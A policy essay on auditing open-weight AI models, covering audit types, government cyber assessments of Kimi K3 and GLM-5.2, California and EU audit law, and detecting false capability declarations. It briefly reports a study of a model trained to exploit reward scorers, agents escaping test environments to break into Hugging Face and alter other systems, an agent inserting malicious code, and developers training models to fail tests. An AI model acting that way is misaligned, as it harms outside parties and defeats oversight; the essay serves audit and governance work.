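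Only a model audit produces a capability profile. In a governance audit, the auditor might confirm that a company ran a cyberattack test and that a manager approved the result, without running the model. In an application audit, the auditor sees the model through the product's filters and instructions, and mostly on the tasks the product is meant for. A chatbot restricted to mortgage questions may run on a model that can write exploits. Many uploads to hosting platforms also come from individuals who have no organisation or product to audit.

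Mökander and colleagues recommend that model audits cover properties that relate to specific risks, carry over to later applications and are measurable with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness and information security, meaning how hard it is to extract training data from the model. They also favour open-ended investigation in these audits, because no fixed standard could cover everything a generative model might do. An auditor can follow up an unexpected ability, whereas a developer completing a self-assessment only has to answer the questions on the form.

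The next step is to arrange access. An auditor who can only send queries sees what an ordinary customer sees. An auditor with the weights can run any test their budget allows, train the model to stop refusing requests, and examine its internal activity. An auditor who also has internal documents can study the training data, earlier test results and the reasons for design decisions. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the middle level of access.

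The auditor then runs the tests, which have the same problems with elicitation and sampling error as a developer's tests. But an auditor can use private questions, which cannot have been in the training data.

The developer should have a chance to reply before the audit report is final, because the auditor may have set up the tests incorrectly. The BGE embedding models, for example, performed worse than their developers had reported until the testers added the right prefixes. The reply needs a deadline, and the auditor should keep control of the conclusions, or the developer could negotiate a lower score.

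An audit report should state the audit's limits. The California law AB 1405 (reproduced by CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to describe anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. Reports on hosted models should also identify the exact files tested. Mökander and colleagues note that developers keep retraining and re-uploading open models on sites such as Hugging Face, which makes it hard to know which version to audit and when.

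### What deeper access reveals

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how auditors' access to a model affects what they find. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring systems used to train such models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

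Four teams are a small sample, and a hidden objective is not the same as a hidden capability. But access to the training data helped the three successful teams, and most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. An auditor who downloads a model from a hosting platform therefore usually has less information than those teams had.

A government test of Kimi K3 shows what auditors can learn with limited access. Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service, on 16 July 2026, and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only selected tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single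 benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

The institutes still found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help once someone had given it initial access, although the simulation had no active defenders. They published this while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot has since released them.

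The institutes also tested several closed US models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so that blocked requests would not hide the models' capabilities. An auditor with an ordinary customer account would have tested the models and their filters together, and might have reported a lower capability.

### A government test compared with the developer's card

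GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has both a model card and an outside assessment, so the two can be compared directly. The card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, gives 19 rows of scores for reasoning, coding and tool use. It is better than most cards because its footnotes list token limits, temperatures and testing software, and because outside organisations ran three of the tests. But it gives no results for cyberattacks or for how well the model resists misuse.

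CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It first reproduced two of the developer's scores to check that its set-up worked, then ran its own tests.

| Subject | Developer's card | CAISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, GPQA Diamond | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Software engineering | 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro; Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% | 41.7% on PortBench, a private test; Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% |
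| Developing exploits, ExploitBench | None | 21.4%; Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% |
| Public attacks that try to hijack an agent | None | No attack succeeded |
| Refusing to develop exploits | None | Refused none of 10 tasks |

CAISI found no sign that Z.ai had invented any of the scores CAISI checked. It disagreed with a broader claim in Z.ai's announcement, which placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. The two sides used different tests, so both sets of scores could be correct. In the model card's table, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on eight of the nine coding rows.

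The assessment's main contribution was information about cyber abilities, which the card left out. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, about equal to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. A platform with a cyber threshold would have needed this information. A compulsory declaration would at least have required Z.ai to run a cyber test or admit that it had not.

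CAISI also benefited from the developer's card. It used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so an auditor who ignored the developer's instructions would have underestimated the model.

The resulting capability profile still had gaps. In biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It also tested a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users, and did not remove the model's trained refusals. CAISI's scores, like a developer's, are lower bounds on what the model can do.

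Even auditors' figures for the same model can differ. The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. The testers may have changed the set-up between the two. If the threshold for the high-impact class were 23%, GLM-5.2's class would depend on which official result a platform used.

### What California's new laws count as an audit

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit".

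Both laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Such an audit examines governance and does not measure capabilities. An auditor could check whether a frontier developer had followed the risk framework it published under SB 53, including whether it had run the tests it promised, without having to repeat those tests.

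Designated organisations may still measure capabilities. They must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. This suggests that legislators expected some of them to test models. But a test that only measures capabilities appears to fall outside the definition, so university researchers could apparently keep testing downloaded models after 2029 without registering.

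Under California's SB 813, nobody has to hire a verification organisation or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in the state, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. Neither of the new laws gives hosting platforms a role.

Earlier versions of SB 813 went further. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises one that would have helped developers in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If an approved private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. According to the California Assembly analysis, a later version also counted an assessment under an "advanced safety standard" as an audit. Such a standard could have included capability tests.

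Amendments on 24 August removed the planned state commission and the instruction to develop standards. BSA, a software-industry group, welcomed this. It argued that third-party audits create problems, and that companies can develop AI responsibly without them by using impact assessments and risk-management programmes. In the enacted version, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. This protects people harmed by a badly audited model, but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit that no law requires.

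According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Connecticut and Virginia already had laws that provide for independent verification of AI.

### Evaluations by the European Commission

The European Commission has a stronger power because it can test a model without the developer's agreement. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law. It can also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

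The Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer who refuses. Before the Commission demands access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, so a developer's self-assessment can help officials decide what to test themselves.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work, how it selects outside experts and how they take part. These rules matter because Article 92 itself does not prescribe a set of tests or a level of elicitation.

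Officials can download an open-weight model like anyone else, so their power to investigate under Article 92 is most useful for obtaining information that is not in the repository. The article does not require models to be tested before release, so an evaluation may begin only after other people have copies.

### The US review and open-weight models

The US government also reviews the safety of AI models under a voluntary programme, but has published little about it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, August 2026) reports that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. They argued that open models let smaller companies compete.

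MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, but Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision should not exempt the newer version from the testing that the older one needed.

Opponents of including open models reply that a review would be pointless, because anyone with the weights can strip out the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning the model or distilling it into a new one. This understates the difference, since the company behind a closed model can watch for such attempts and block the accounts involved. But the objection applies only to a review of safeguards, and if users can remove those, it becomes more important to know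 what the model can do without them.

Another objection is that the government could not enforce the result, because once developers have published the weights, people abroad can download them whatever US law requires. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that a US ban could reach both. Laws against other harmful material are also useful even though some people break them. MacCarthy accepts that companies and servers outside US jurisdiction would remain a problem, and proposes cooperation with China.

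A ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users but not from a determined group that already had a copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK institute's warning that the cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Despite the exclusion, the government still gets some information, since CAISI tested both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI can test any published open-weight model without an agreement, but it would need one to test an unreleased closed model. The government mainly loses time, and any influence over the release that an earlier review would have given it.

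### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who neither built a model nor works for its developer may still want the developer's business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides strong evidence on how much this matters. The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

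The trial covered 473 plants over two years. Of these, 233 moved to a new system in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (tiny particles in the smoke), when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system.

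The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new way of choosing and paying auditors. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than AI evaluations, whose scores depend on elicitation. Still, the old system in Gujarat had the same basic structure as a market in which AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

California's laws permit such a market. SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept payment from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But the auditor may still expect a disappointed developer to hire someone else next time. Neither law assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund.

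AB 1405 does address several other conflicts of interest. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or seek a job with the developer during the audit. They also may not staff the audit with anyone who, as the developer's employee, had a material role in its subject during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law lets them take one as soon as the audit ends.

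Auditors may also depend on developers for computing resources. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Stan reports that the investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which the company supplied free, and worked with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A small organisation might be unable to carry out such work if the company under investigation withheld its help, though OpenAI's help is not evidence that it influenced the findings.

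People may distrust an auditor even if it is independent of developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Government institutes do not need fees from developers, but governments have their own interests. CAISI, for instance, compares Chinese models with those of US companies. Publishing detailed methods, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, lets others check for bias. Anyone with enough computing power can also rerun CAISI's public tests on the same weights.

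### Delay, capacity and accidents during tests

Outside testing can take weeks. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. If Hugging Face had held the model until the assessment was complete, the 22-day delay would have been about a third of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models at its own release. A delay of that length would hurt a developer competing on speed. Without a hold, anyone could download GLM-5.2 for three weeks before CAISI had finished measuring its cyber abilities.

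The number of auditors is a harder limit. If a team needs 22 days for each model and handles one at a time, auditing all of the roughly 2,500 models that people upload to Hugging Face each day would require 55,000 teams. Auditing one upload in a thousand would still require 55 teams, and someone would have to decide which uploads most need an audit. Simple models would take much less time than GLM-5.2, but full audits of every upload are clearly not feasible.

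Running a registry of auditors costs money on top of the audits themselves. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the responsible agency's estimate for an earlier version of the registry as $5 million to $10 million a year.

Tests can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. MacCarthy describes a cybersecurity test of Muse Spark 1.1 in which Irregular, an independent testing company, misconfigured the test environment. The model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model publicly. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project.

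Developers have similar accidents, as OpenAI did when its models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Requiring every uploader of a capable model to run cyberattack tests could therefore create new risks, especially if hobbyists ran them on ordinary computers connected to the internet. A platform or public institute could provide an isolated environment where developers run these tests. Audits by a few experienced teams would also be easier to supervise than thousands of self-assessments, but an error by one team could affect many models.

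### Self-assessment and audits compared

The table compares a compulsory self-assessment at upload with an independent model audit.

| | Self-assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Varies with the developer's skill and honesty | Usually better where the auditor has more skill or private tests |
| Coverage | Potentially every upload | A small share of uploads |
| Speed | Can finish before release | Days to weeks, often starting after release |
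| Cost | From less than a dollar for a simple automated test; the developer pays | High for each model; the developer or the public pays |
| Knowledge of the model | Training data, methods and earlier versions | Often only the weights and the card |
| Conflict of interest | A low score can spare the developer extra duties | Smaller, but serious if the developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Accountability | The person who signs is responsible for the answers | Responsibility may be split between developer and auditor |

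The main advantage of self-assessment is that the developer knows how the model was made. A developer who fine-tuned a small text model on exploit code knows that it needs a cyberattack test. An auditor with only the weights might spend most of the budget on chemistry, biology and persuasion tests before noticing anything unusual, or might stop after the model scores poorly to middling on general benchmarks.

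Developers can also test earlier. Measuring a model several times during training and comparing the results may reveal a dangerous ability while it is still weak. Developers can also test a version that they have not yet trained to refuse requests. If the results are worrying, they can remove some of the training data or change the next stage of training. Such changes may cost far more by the time an outside auditor sees the finished model. Moonshot, for example, acted on its own test results when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights.

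The difference in accuracy between audits and self-assessment depends on the developer. A specialist institute will probably elicit more of a model's abilities than the hobbyist who developed it can. A leading AI company may be better than any outsider at eliciting its own model's abilities, because it knows which prompts and tools work and has the resources to run long tests. But that company also has the most to gain from a low score near a threshold. If an auditor's score were higher than the company's, that would be strong evidence of under-declaration or weak testing, while a lower score might only mean that the auditor had tried less hard.

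Self-assessment covers more models and costs less than independent auditing, because it divides the work among all the developers. An audit is easier to justify for a model that is near a threshold or has a high-risk speciality. The developer's own results can then shorten the audit by showing which prompts worked and which domains remain untested.

A signed declaration makes accountability clearer by naming one responsible person. With an audit, the developer can blame the auditor for missing a danger, and the auditor can reply that the developer withheld documents. California's laws allow both to be held responsible for their mistakes. The agency can remove a registered auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General, and a developer cannot escape a lawsuit just by producing a favourable audit. But these rules apply to audits of internal controls, so someone who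 tests an uploaded model's capabilities and gets the answer badly wrong may face no penalty under either law.

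## Detecting false declarations and choosing which models to audit

Developers have reason to overstate a model's capabilities in a model card's capability declaration, because high scores attract users, and to understate them, because low scores keep the model out of the high-impact class. A developer can often do both, by reporting excellent results in coding and science and poor results in the few dangerous domains that determine the class. Platforms therefore have most reason to doubt low scores in those domains, especially when scores for related skills are high. A model that excels at finding software bugs is unlikely to be very poor at exploiting them, although there can be an honest explanation. Moonshot, for example, deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

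### Why silence is easier to handle than lying

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines when sellers reveal what they know about their products, using the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A rational buyer will assume that a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". The buyer will likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

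In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer presumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything. Economists call this unravelling. The best seller discloses first, then the second best, and so on until only the worst is left, with nothing to gain by disclosing.

Like the suspicious buyer, a regulator can assume the worst and treat every undeclared model as high-impact. Developers of the weakest models would then declare first to escape the extra duties, and others would follow until only the most capable models remained undeclared. Counting "unknown" as "yes" on the upload form applies the same rule.

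But *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that unravelling requires antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. If nobody can check a declaration, the developer of a powerful model can enter the same low scores as the developer of a weak one.

Capability scores are also harder to verify than a number of apples, because a model may fail a test only because the elicitation was weak. Milgrom's result also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer who tried five prompts and reported only the lowest score would break that assumption, even though the score was real.

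A developer with a worrying cyberattack score could claim not to have run the test, since some developers really won't have run it. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises a result by Dye (1985) that if some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers of poor goods can stay silent and pass as uninformed. A duty to disclose can also discourage testing. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. The upload form should therefore require developers to run specified tests, not just to share any results they have.

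Grossman also considers qualities that buyers can't verify, such as how well a car was built. Buyers can't easily judge this, but they can see whether the car breaks down. Promising to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a reliable car much less than it costs the maker of a bad one. Similarly, a developer could pay a deposit that it would lose if an independent test within a year put the model above the threshold.

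The comparison with cars is imperfect because Grossman assumes the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. A model's later score also depends on improvements in prompts and tools, so the terms of the deposit would have to specify the test method in advance. Many hobbyists couldn't afford a deposit, so it would suit companies whose models score close to the threshold.

### When under-declaring pays

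A developer who considers only money will compare the cost avoided by under-declaring, C, with the expected penalty. If q is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, under-declaring pays when:

C > q × F

Suppose, for illustration, that the extra duties for a high-impact model cost $200,000 and the penalty for a false declaration is $1 million. Lying is then unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeds 20%. If the penalty is instead $5,000 a day and the false declaration stays up for 40 days, the penalty totals $200,000, so even a developer who is certain to be caught loses nothing by lying.

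This assumes that a developer who is caught keeps the $200,000. If the authority also makes the developer carry out the avoided duties, lying saves money only when it goes undetected, and the condition becomes:

(1 − q) × C > q × F

The chance of detection must then exceed about 17% with the $1 million penalty and 50% with the $200,000 penalty. Requiring late compliance therefore makes the most difference when penalties are small.

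The chance of detection is the product of several chances. Suppose an auditor examines 30% of the relevant models and recognises 80% of the false declarations among them, and the authority can identify and fine half of the developers responsible. The overall chance is 12%, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.67 million. For an anonymous account in another country, the chance of collecting a fine may be close to zero, so a larger fine would not deter its owner.

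McKernon and colleagues argue that fixed fines are hard to calibrate because both small academic teams and very rich companies develop models. They prefer fines based on a percentage of annual turnover, with daily fines as an alternative. Their precedents include Volkswagen's $4.3 billion US fine for installing software that cheated emissions tests, which equalled about 1.9% of a year's sales revenue. A turnover-based fine would do little to deter a hobbyist with no turnover, so the authority would also need other sanctions, such as suspending the account.

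The registry proposal's main sanction would be to fine businesses that didn't check that any qualifying model they use is on the government registry. This would make an unregistered model hard to sell even if the government couldn't penalize its developer. However, businesses wouldn't have to check models below the registry's thresholds, so a developer could make a model appear exempt by understating its size or compute. If every upload had a declaration and an identifier, the authority could cancel the identifier when it found a false declaration, and businesses could look up whether a model's identifier was still valid.

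Large penalties also create a risk for honest developers. If checks wrongly flagged 1% of honest uploads and every flag led to a $1 million fine, the expected cost of an honest upload would be $10,000, which few hobbyists would accept. The authority should therefore repeat the test with the developer's own settings and hear their explanation before it imposes a penalty. It can move a model to a higher class on weaker evidence, because reclassification doesn't require proof that the developer lied.

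### What a platform can check

The number of parameters is the easiest entry to check. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that software can read the size of every block of weights from the start of a Safetensors file, using small requests instead of downloading the whole file. Hugging Face already does this on its site. A host can use the result to catch a developer who declares 7 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter model.

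To check a model's declared ancestry, a platform can first compare the parent named in the model card with the one named in the configuration file. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found no discrepancies among models that named a parent in both. This is weak evidence that the declarations are honest, because the uploader controls both files.

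Comparing weights is more informative. The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir raises a consistency warning only if the uploader made an explicit claim about the model's ancestry and the weights strongly contradict it. It doesn't count a missing parent field as a false statement, which is fair to careless uploaders but lets dishonest ones avoid the warning by leaving the field empty. A platform could prevent this by requiring every uploader to name a parent or state that they trained the model from scratch.

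Other methods compare models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives two models the same random prompts, counts how often they choose the same next token, and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of the true parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were correct. The tests did not cover developers who deliberately disguise a model's origin. The share of correct reports would also be lower on a real platform, where a much larger proportion of pairs are unrelated.

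A model may have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* presents a method for listing the likely ones while limiting the chance of leaving any out. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 names. The researchers tested the method on models with up to 3 billion parameters. They describe such tools as a first screen before more expensive checks, such as expert examination.

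High accuracy can also reflect an easy task. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fingerprint based on how models refuse requests identified the right family for all 76 derivatives tested, including merged and compressed ones. But the test only involved choosing among six known families, which is easier than deciding whether a model has any known parent.

Two models can be similar without one being derived from the other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models favour internally when processing 250 factual prompts. Models trained independently on identical data had an overlap of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. A platform that treated high overlap as proof of copying would wrongly accuse developers who had only used the same public dataset.

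Weight comparisons can also miss real relationships between models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that earlier methods often could not distinguish models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models. The paper's method measures how the overall magnitude of the weights changes from layer to layer, and it separated these groups better in tests on more than 110 pairs. This could help a platform question a company's claim that a new model is unrelated to its earlier high-impact one.

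Platforms can also run benchmarks themselves. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one project spent about $40,000 to test 9 models on 9 benchmarks of multi-step tasks, or about $490 per model per benchmark. At that rate, running one such benchmark on 2,500 uploads a day would cost more than $1.2 million daily, so platforms would have to reserve these tests for suspicious or high-scoring models.

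A difference between two scores can be due to chance. If the developer and the platform each test a model on 200 different questions and get about 60%, a gap of up to roughly 9 points is within the usual 95% margin of error. A developer could report 59% for a model that really scores 66%, and the platform often couldn't prove the lie. But if the platform also measured 66% and the threshold was 65%, it could still send the model for a longer test.

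A developer's publicity can also help detect false declarations. If a company declares a poor cyberattack score but advertises the model as an expert at breaking into networks, software can flag the contradiction, though it cannot determine which statement is false. Publicity can itself be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Reflection-70B, which its developer marketed as a breakthrough in 2024, but outsiders compared weights and found that the claims did not hold up. The check also misses any dangerous ability that a developer neither declares nor advertises.

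User reports can reveal abilities that no test covered, as in the GPT-4chan case that Gorwa and Veale describe. But staff must separate useful evidence from mistakes and attacks by rivals.

| Check | Approximate cost per model | Known accuracy | How a false declaration could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | A few small file requests | Should be exact for standard files | The developer lies about training tokens |
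| Ancestry from weights, Bin Adil and Aamir | Two minutes on an ordinary computer | 13 of 13 parents found, no false matches in 107 comparisons | The developer rearranges the weights or uses distillation |
| Ancestry from answers, Nikolić and colleagues | A modest number of queries | Finds 80–90% of parent–child pairs; 90–95% of reports are correct | The developer disguises the model's answers |
| Simple benchmark | From less than a dollar | Depends on the number of questions and elicitation | The developer trains the model to fail the test |
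| Step-by-step benchmark | About $490 on average | Depends on the number of tasks and elicitation | The developer trains the model to fail the test |
| Comparison with publicity | Little, if automated | Unknown | The developer does not advertise the ability |
| User reports | Staff time | Unknown | Nobody notices or reports the ability |

### Finding 200 models among 2 million

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the models it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a platform has 2 million uploads, of which 200 are high-impact. It runs a test that flags 95% of the high-impact models (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others (its false-alarm rate).

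- High-impact models flagged: 200 × 0.95 = 190
- Other models flagged: 1,999,800 × 0.01 ≈ 20,000

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Following up every flag with a document review would cost about €61 million at €3,000 per review, the lowest price that Marino and colleagues cite.

If truthful answers to a few basic questions first narrow the pool to 5,000 uploads, including all 200 high-impact models, the same test still flags 190 of the high-impact models but only 48 of the other 4,800. About 80% of the flags are then correct, and following them all up would cost about €714,000. The strongest argument for declarations is that they can make an imperfect test much more useful, even if they can't establish a model's capabilities precisely.

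The 1% false-alarm rate may be too optimistic for the smaller pool, since its models are probably more capable than average and closer to the threshold. If the rate rose to 5%, the test would wrongly flag 240 models, and 44% of its 430 flags would be correct. Reviewing 430 models would still be far easier than reviewing 20,000.

The calculation changes when developers of high-impact models understate their compute and falsely answer "no" to the trigger questions. Their models never enter the pool, so the platform doesn't test them.

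| High-impact models with false basic answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Share of the 200 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 48 | 80% | 95% |
| 40 | 152 | 48 | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 95 | 48 | 66% | 48% |

With 40 false answers, the share of flags that are correct falls only from 80% to 76%, but the number of high-impact models missed rises from 10 to 48. A platform that judged its system by that share would hardly notice the increase in missed models.

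Randomly auditing the remaining uploads would rarely find any of the 40 models either. An audit of 1,000 of the almost 2 million uploads would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. Each dishonest developer would face a 0.05% chance of being audited, so with the illustrative $200,000 saving, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter them, even if every audit detected the lie.

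The platform can greatly reduce the number of flags by narrowing the pool with facts it can check itself. Suppose parameter counts and traced ancestry identify 20,000 uploads that might be capable enough to be high-impact even though their developers' answers ruled them out, and that these include all 40 high-impact models wrongly ruled out. Testing the 20,000 would find 38 of those 40 models and produce about 200 false alarms. Together with the original pool, the platform would again find 190 of the 200 high-impact models, with 438 flags to follow up instead of 20,000.

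A step-by-step benchmark costs $490 per model, or almost $10 million for all 20,000 models, so the platform would probably start with a cheaper test. That test might miss small models that learned dangerous skills from a larger one. A developer's unverified answers should be able to add a model to the audit pool, but they should not keep it out when its files suggest that it belongs there.

### Combining declarations with audits

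In a combined system, every developer would answer the short set of trigger questions, and software would fill in what it could from the files and the parent model's declaration. Developers whose answers or files put a model in the pool would run the required tests and sign the results. The platform would then compare the declaration with the files, the traced ancestry and the results of its own short benchmarks. It would publish most models immediately and ask developers to explain any contradictions.

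Independent auditors would examine every model in the highest class, preferably before release. If each audit took the 22 days that the US government's testers needed for GLM-5.2, auditing 200 models would take one team about 12 years, or 12 teams about one year. The authority should assign the auditors, so they don't depend on developers for business.

Auditors would also examine a sample of the other models. Most of that sample should come from uploads with a higher risk of false declarations, such as large models with unusually low scores, models with undeclared parents, and models from accounts that have made false declarations before. Developers should not know in advance whether their models will be chosen. Auditors should also keep some questions private, so that developers can't train a model to fail exactly those questions.

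A smaller part of the audits should be random, to measure how often ordinary declarations are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen declarations contained errors, the platform could estimate an error rate of about 8–12%. It could then rewrite the questions that people misunderstood most often. The sample would be much less informative about rare lies. If auditors found none, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 6,000 of 2 million uploads.

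When an audit raises a model's class, the platform also needs to find that model's derivatives. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map in which each point is a model and each arrow leads from a parent to a model derived from it. A platform with this map could follow the arrows to the affected derivatives and ask for new tests, including from uploaders who had copied a parent's false declaration in good faith.

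Developers should be able to correct a declaration without a penalty if they do so before an auditor contacts them. They may discover a model's ability after release, and a penalty would give them a reason to hide it. The platform would still need to ask for updates, given how rarely developers changed their privacy labels in Apple's app store.

### Ways around the system

Developers may improve a model's test results without making it safer. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem with public report cards, which encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A developer could train a model to fail a known set of cyberattack tasks but leave it able to perform similar attacks. The 95% sensitivity used in the calculations would then be too high for the models that matter most. Keeping the questions private and including further training of the model in the tests would make this evasion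 harder.

Auditors may also have too little time to find such tricks. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers report getting days instead of weeks to study models before release. Tests of security skills are also becoming too expensive to build as they use more computing power. If auditors are rushed, an authority should audit fewer models more thoroughly, because a brief audit that finds nothing may make a false declaration more credible.

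A developer can avoid a strict platform by uploading the weights elsewhere. Developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to move, so a platform's error rate could fall while the overall risk stayed the same. McKernon and colleagues propose that businesses be allowed to use only registered models, which would help because the rule applies wherever a business gets the weights. But they accept that prosecuting individual members of the public would be a poor use of resources, and criminals would ignore the rule.

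A law that punishes only hosts that "knowingly" offer an unlawful model may discourage platforms from running checks. A platform might collect declarations but never compare them with the files. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every large platform to run a minimum set of checks and protecting those that do so in good faith. The protection should end if a platform ignores clear evidence of a false declaration.
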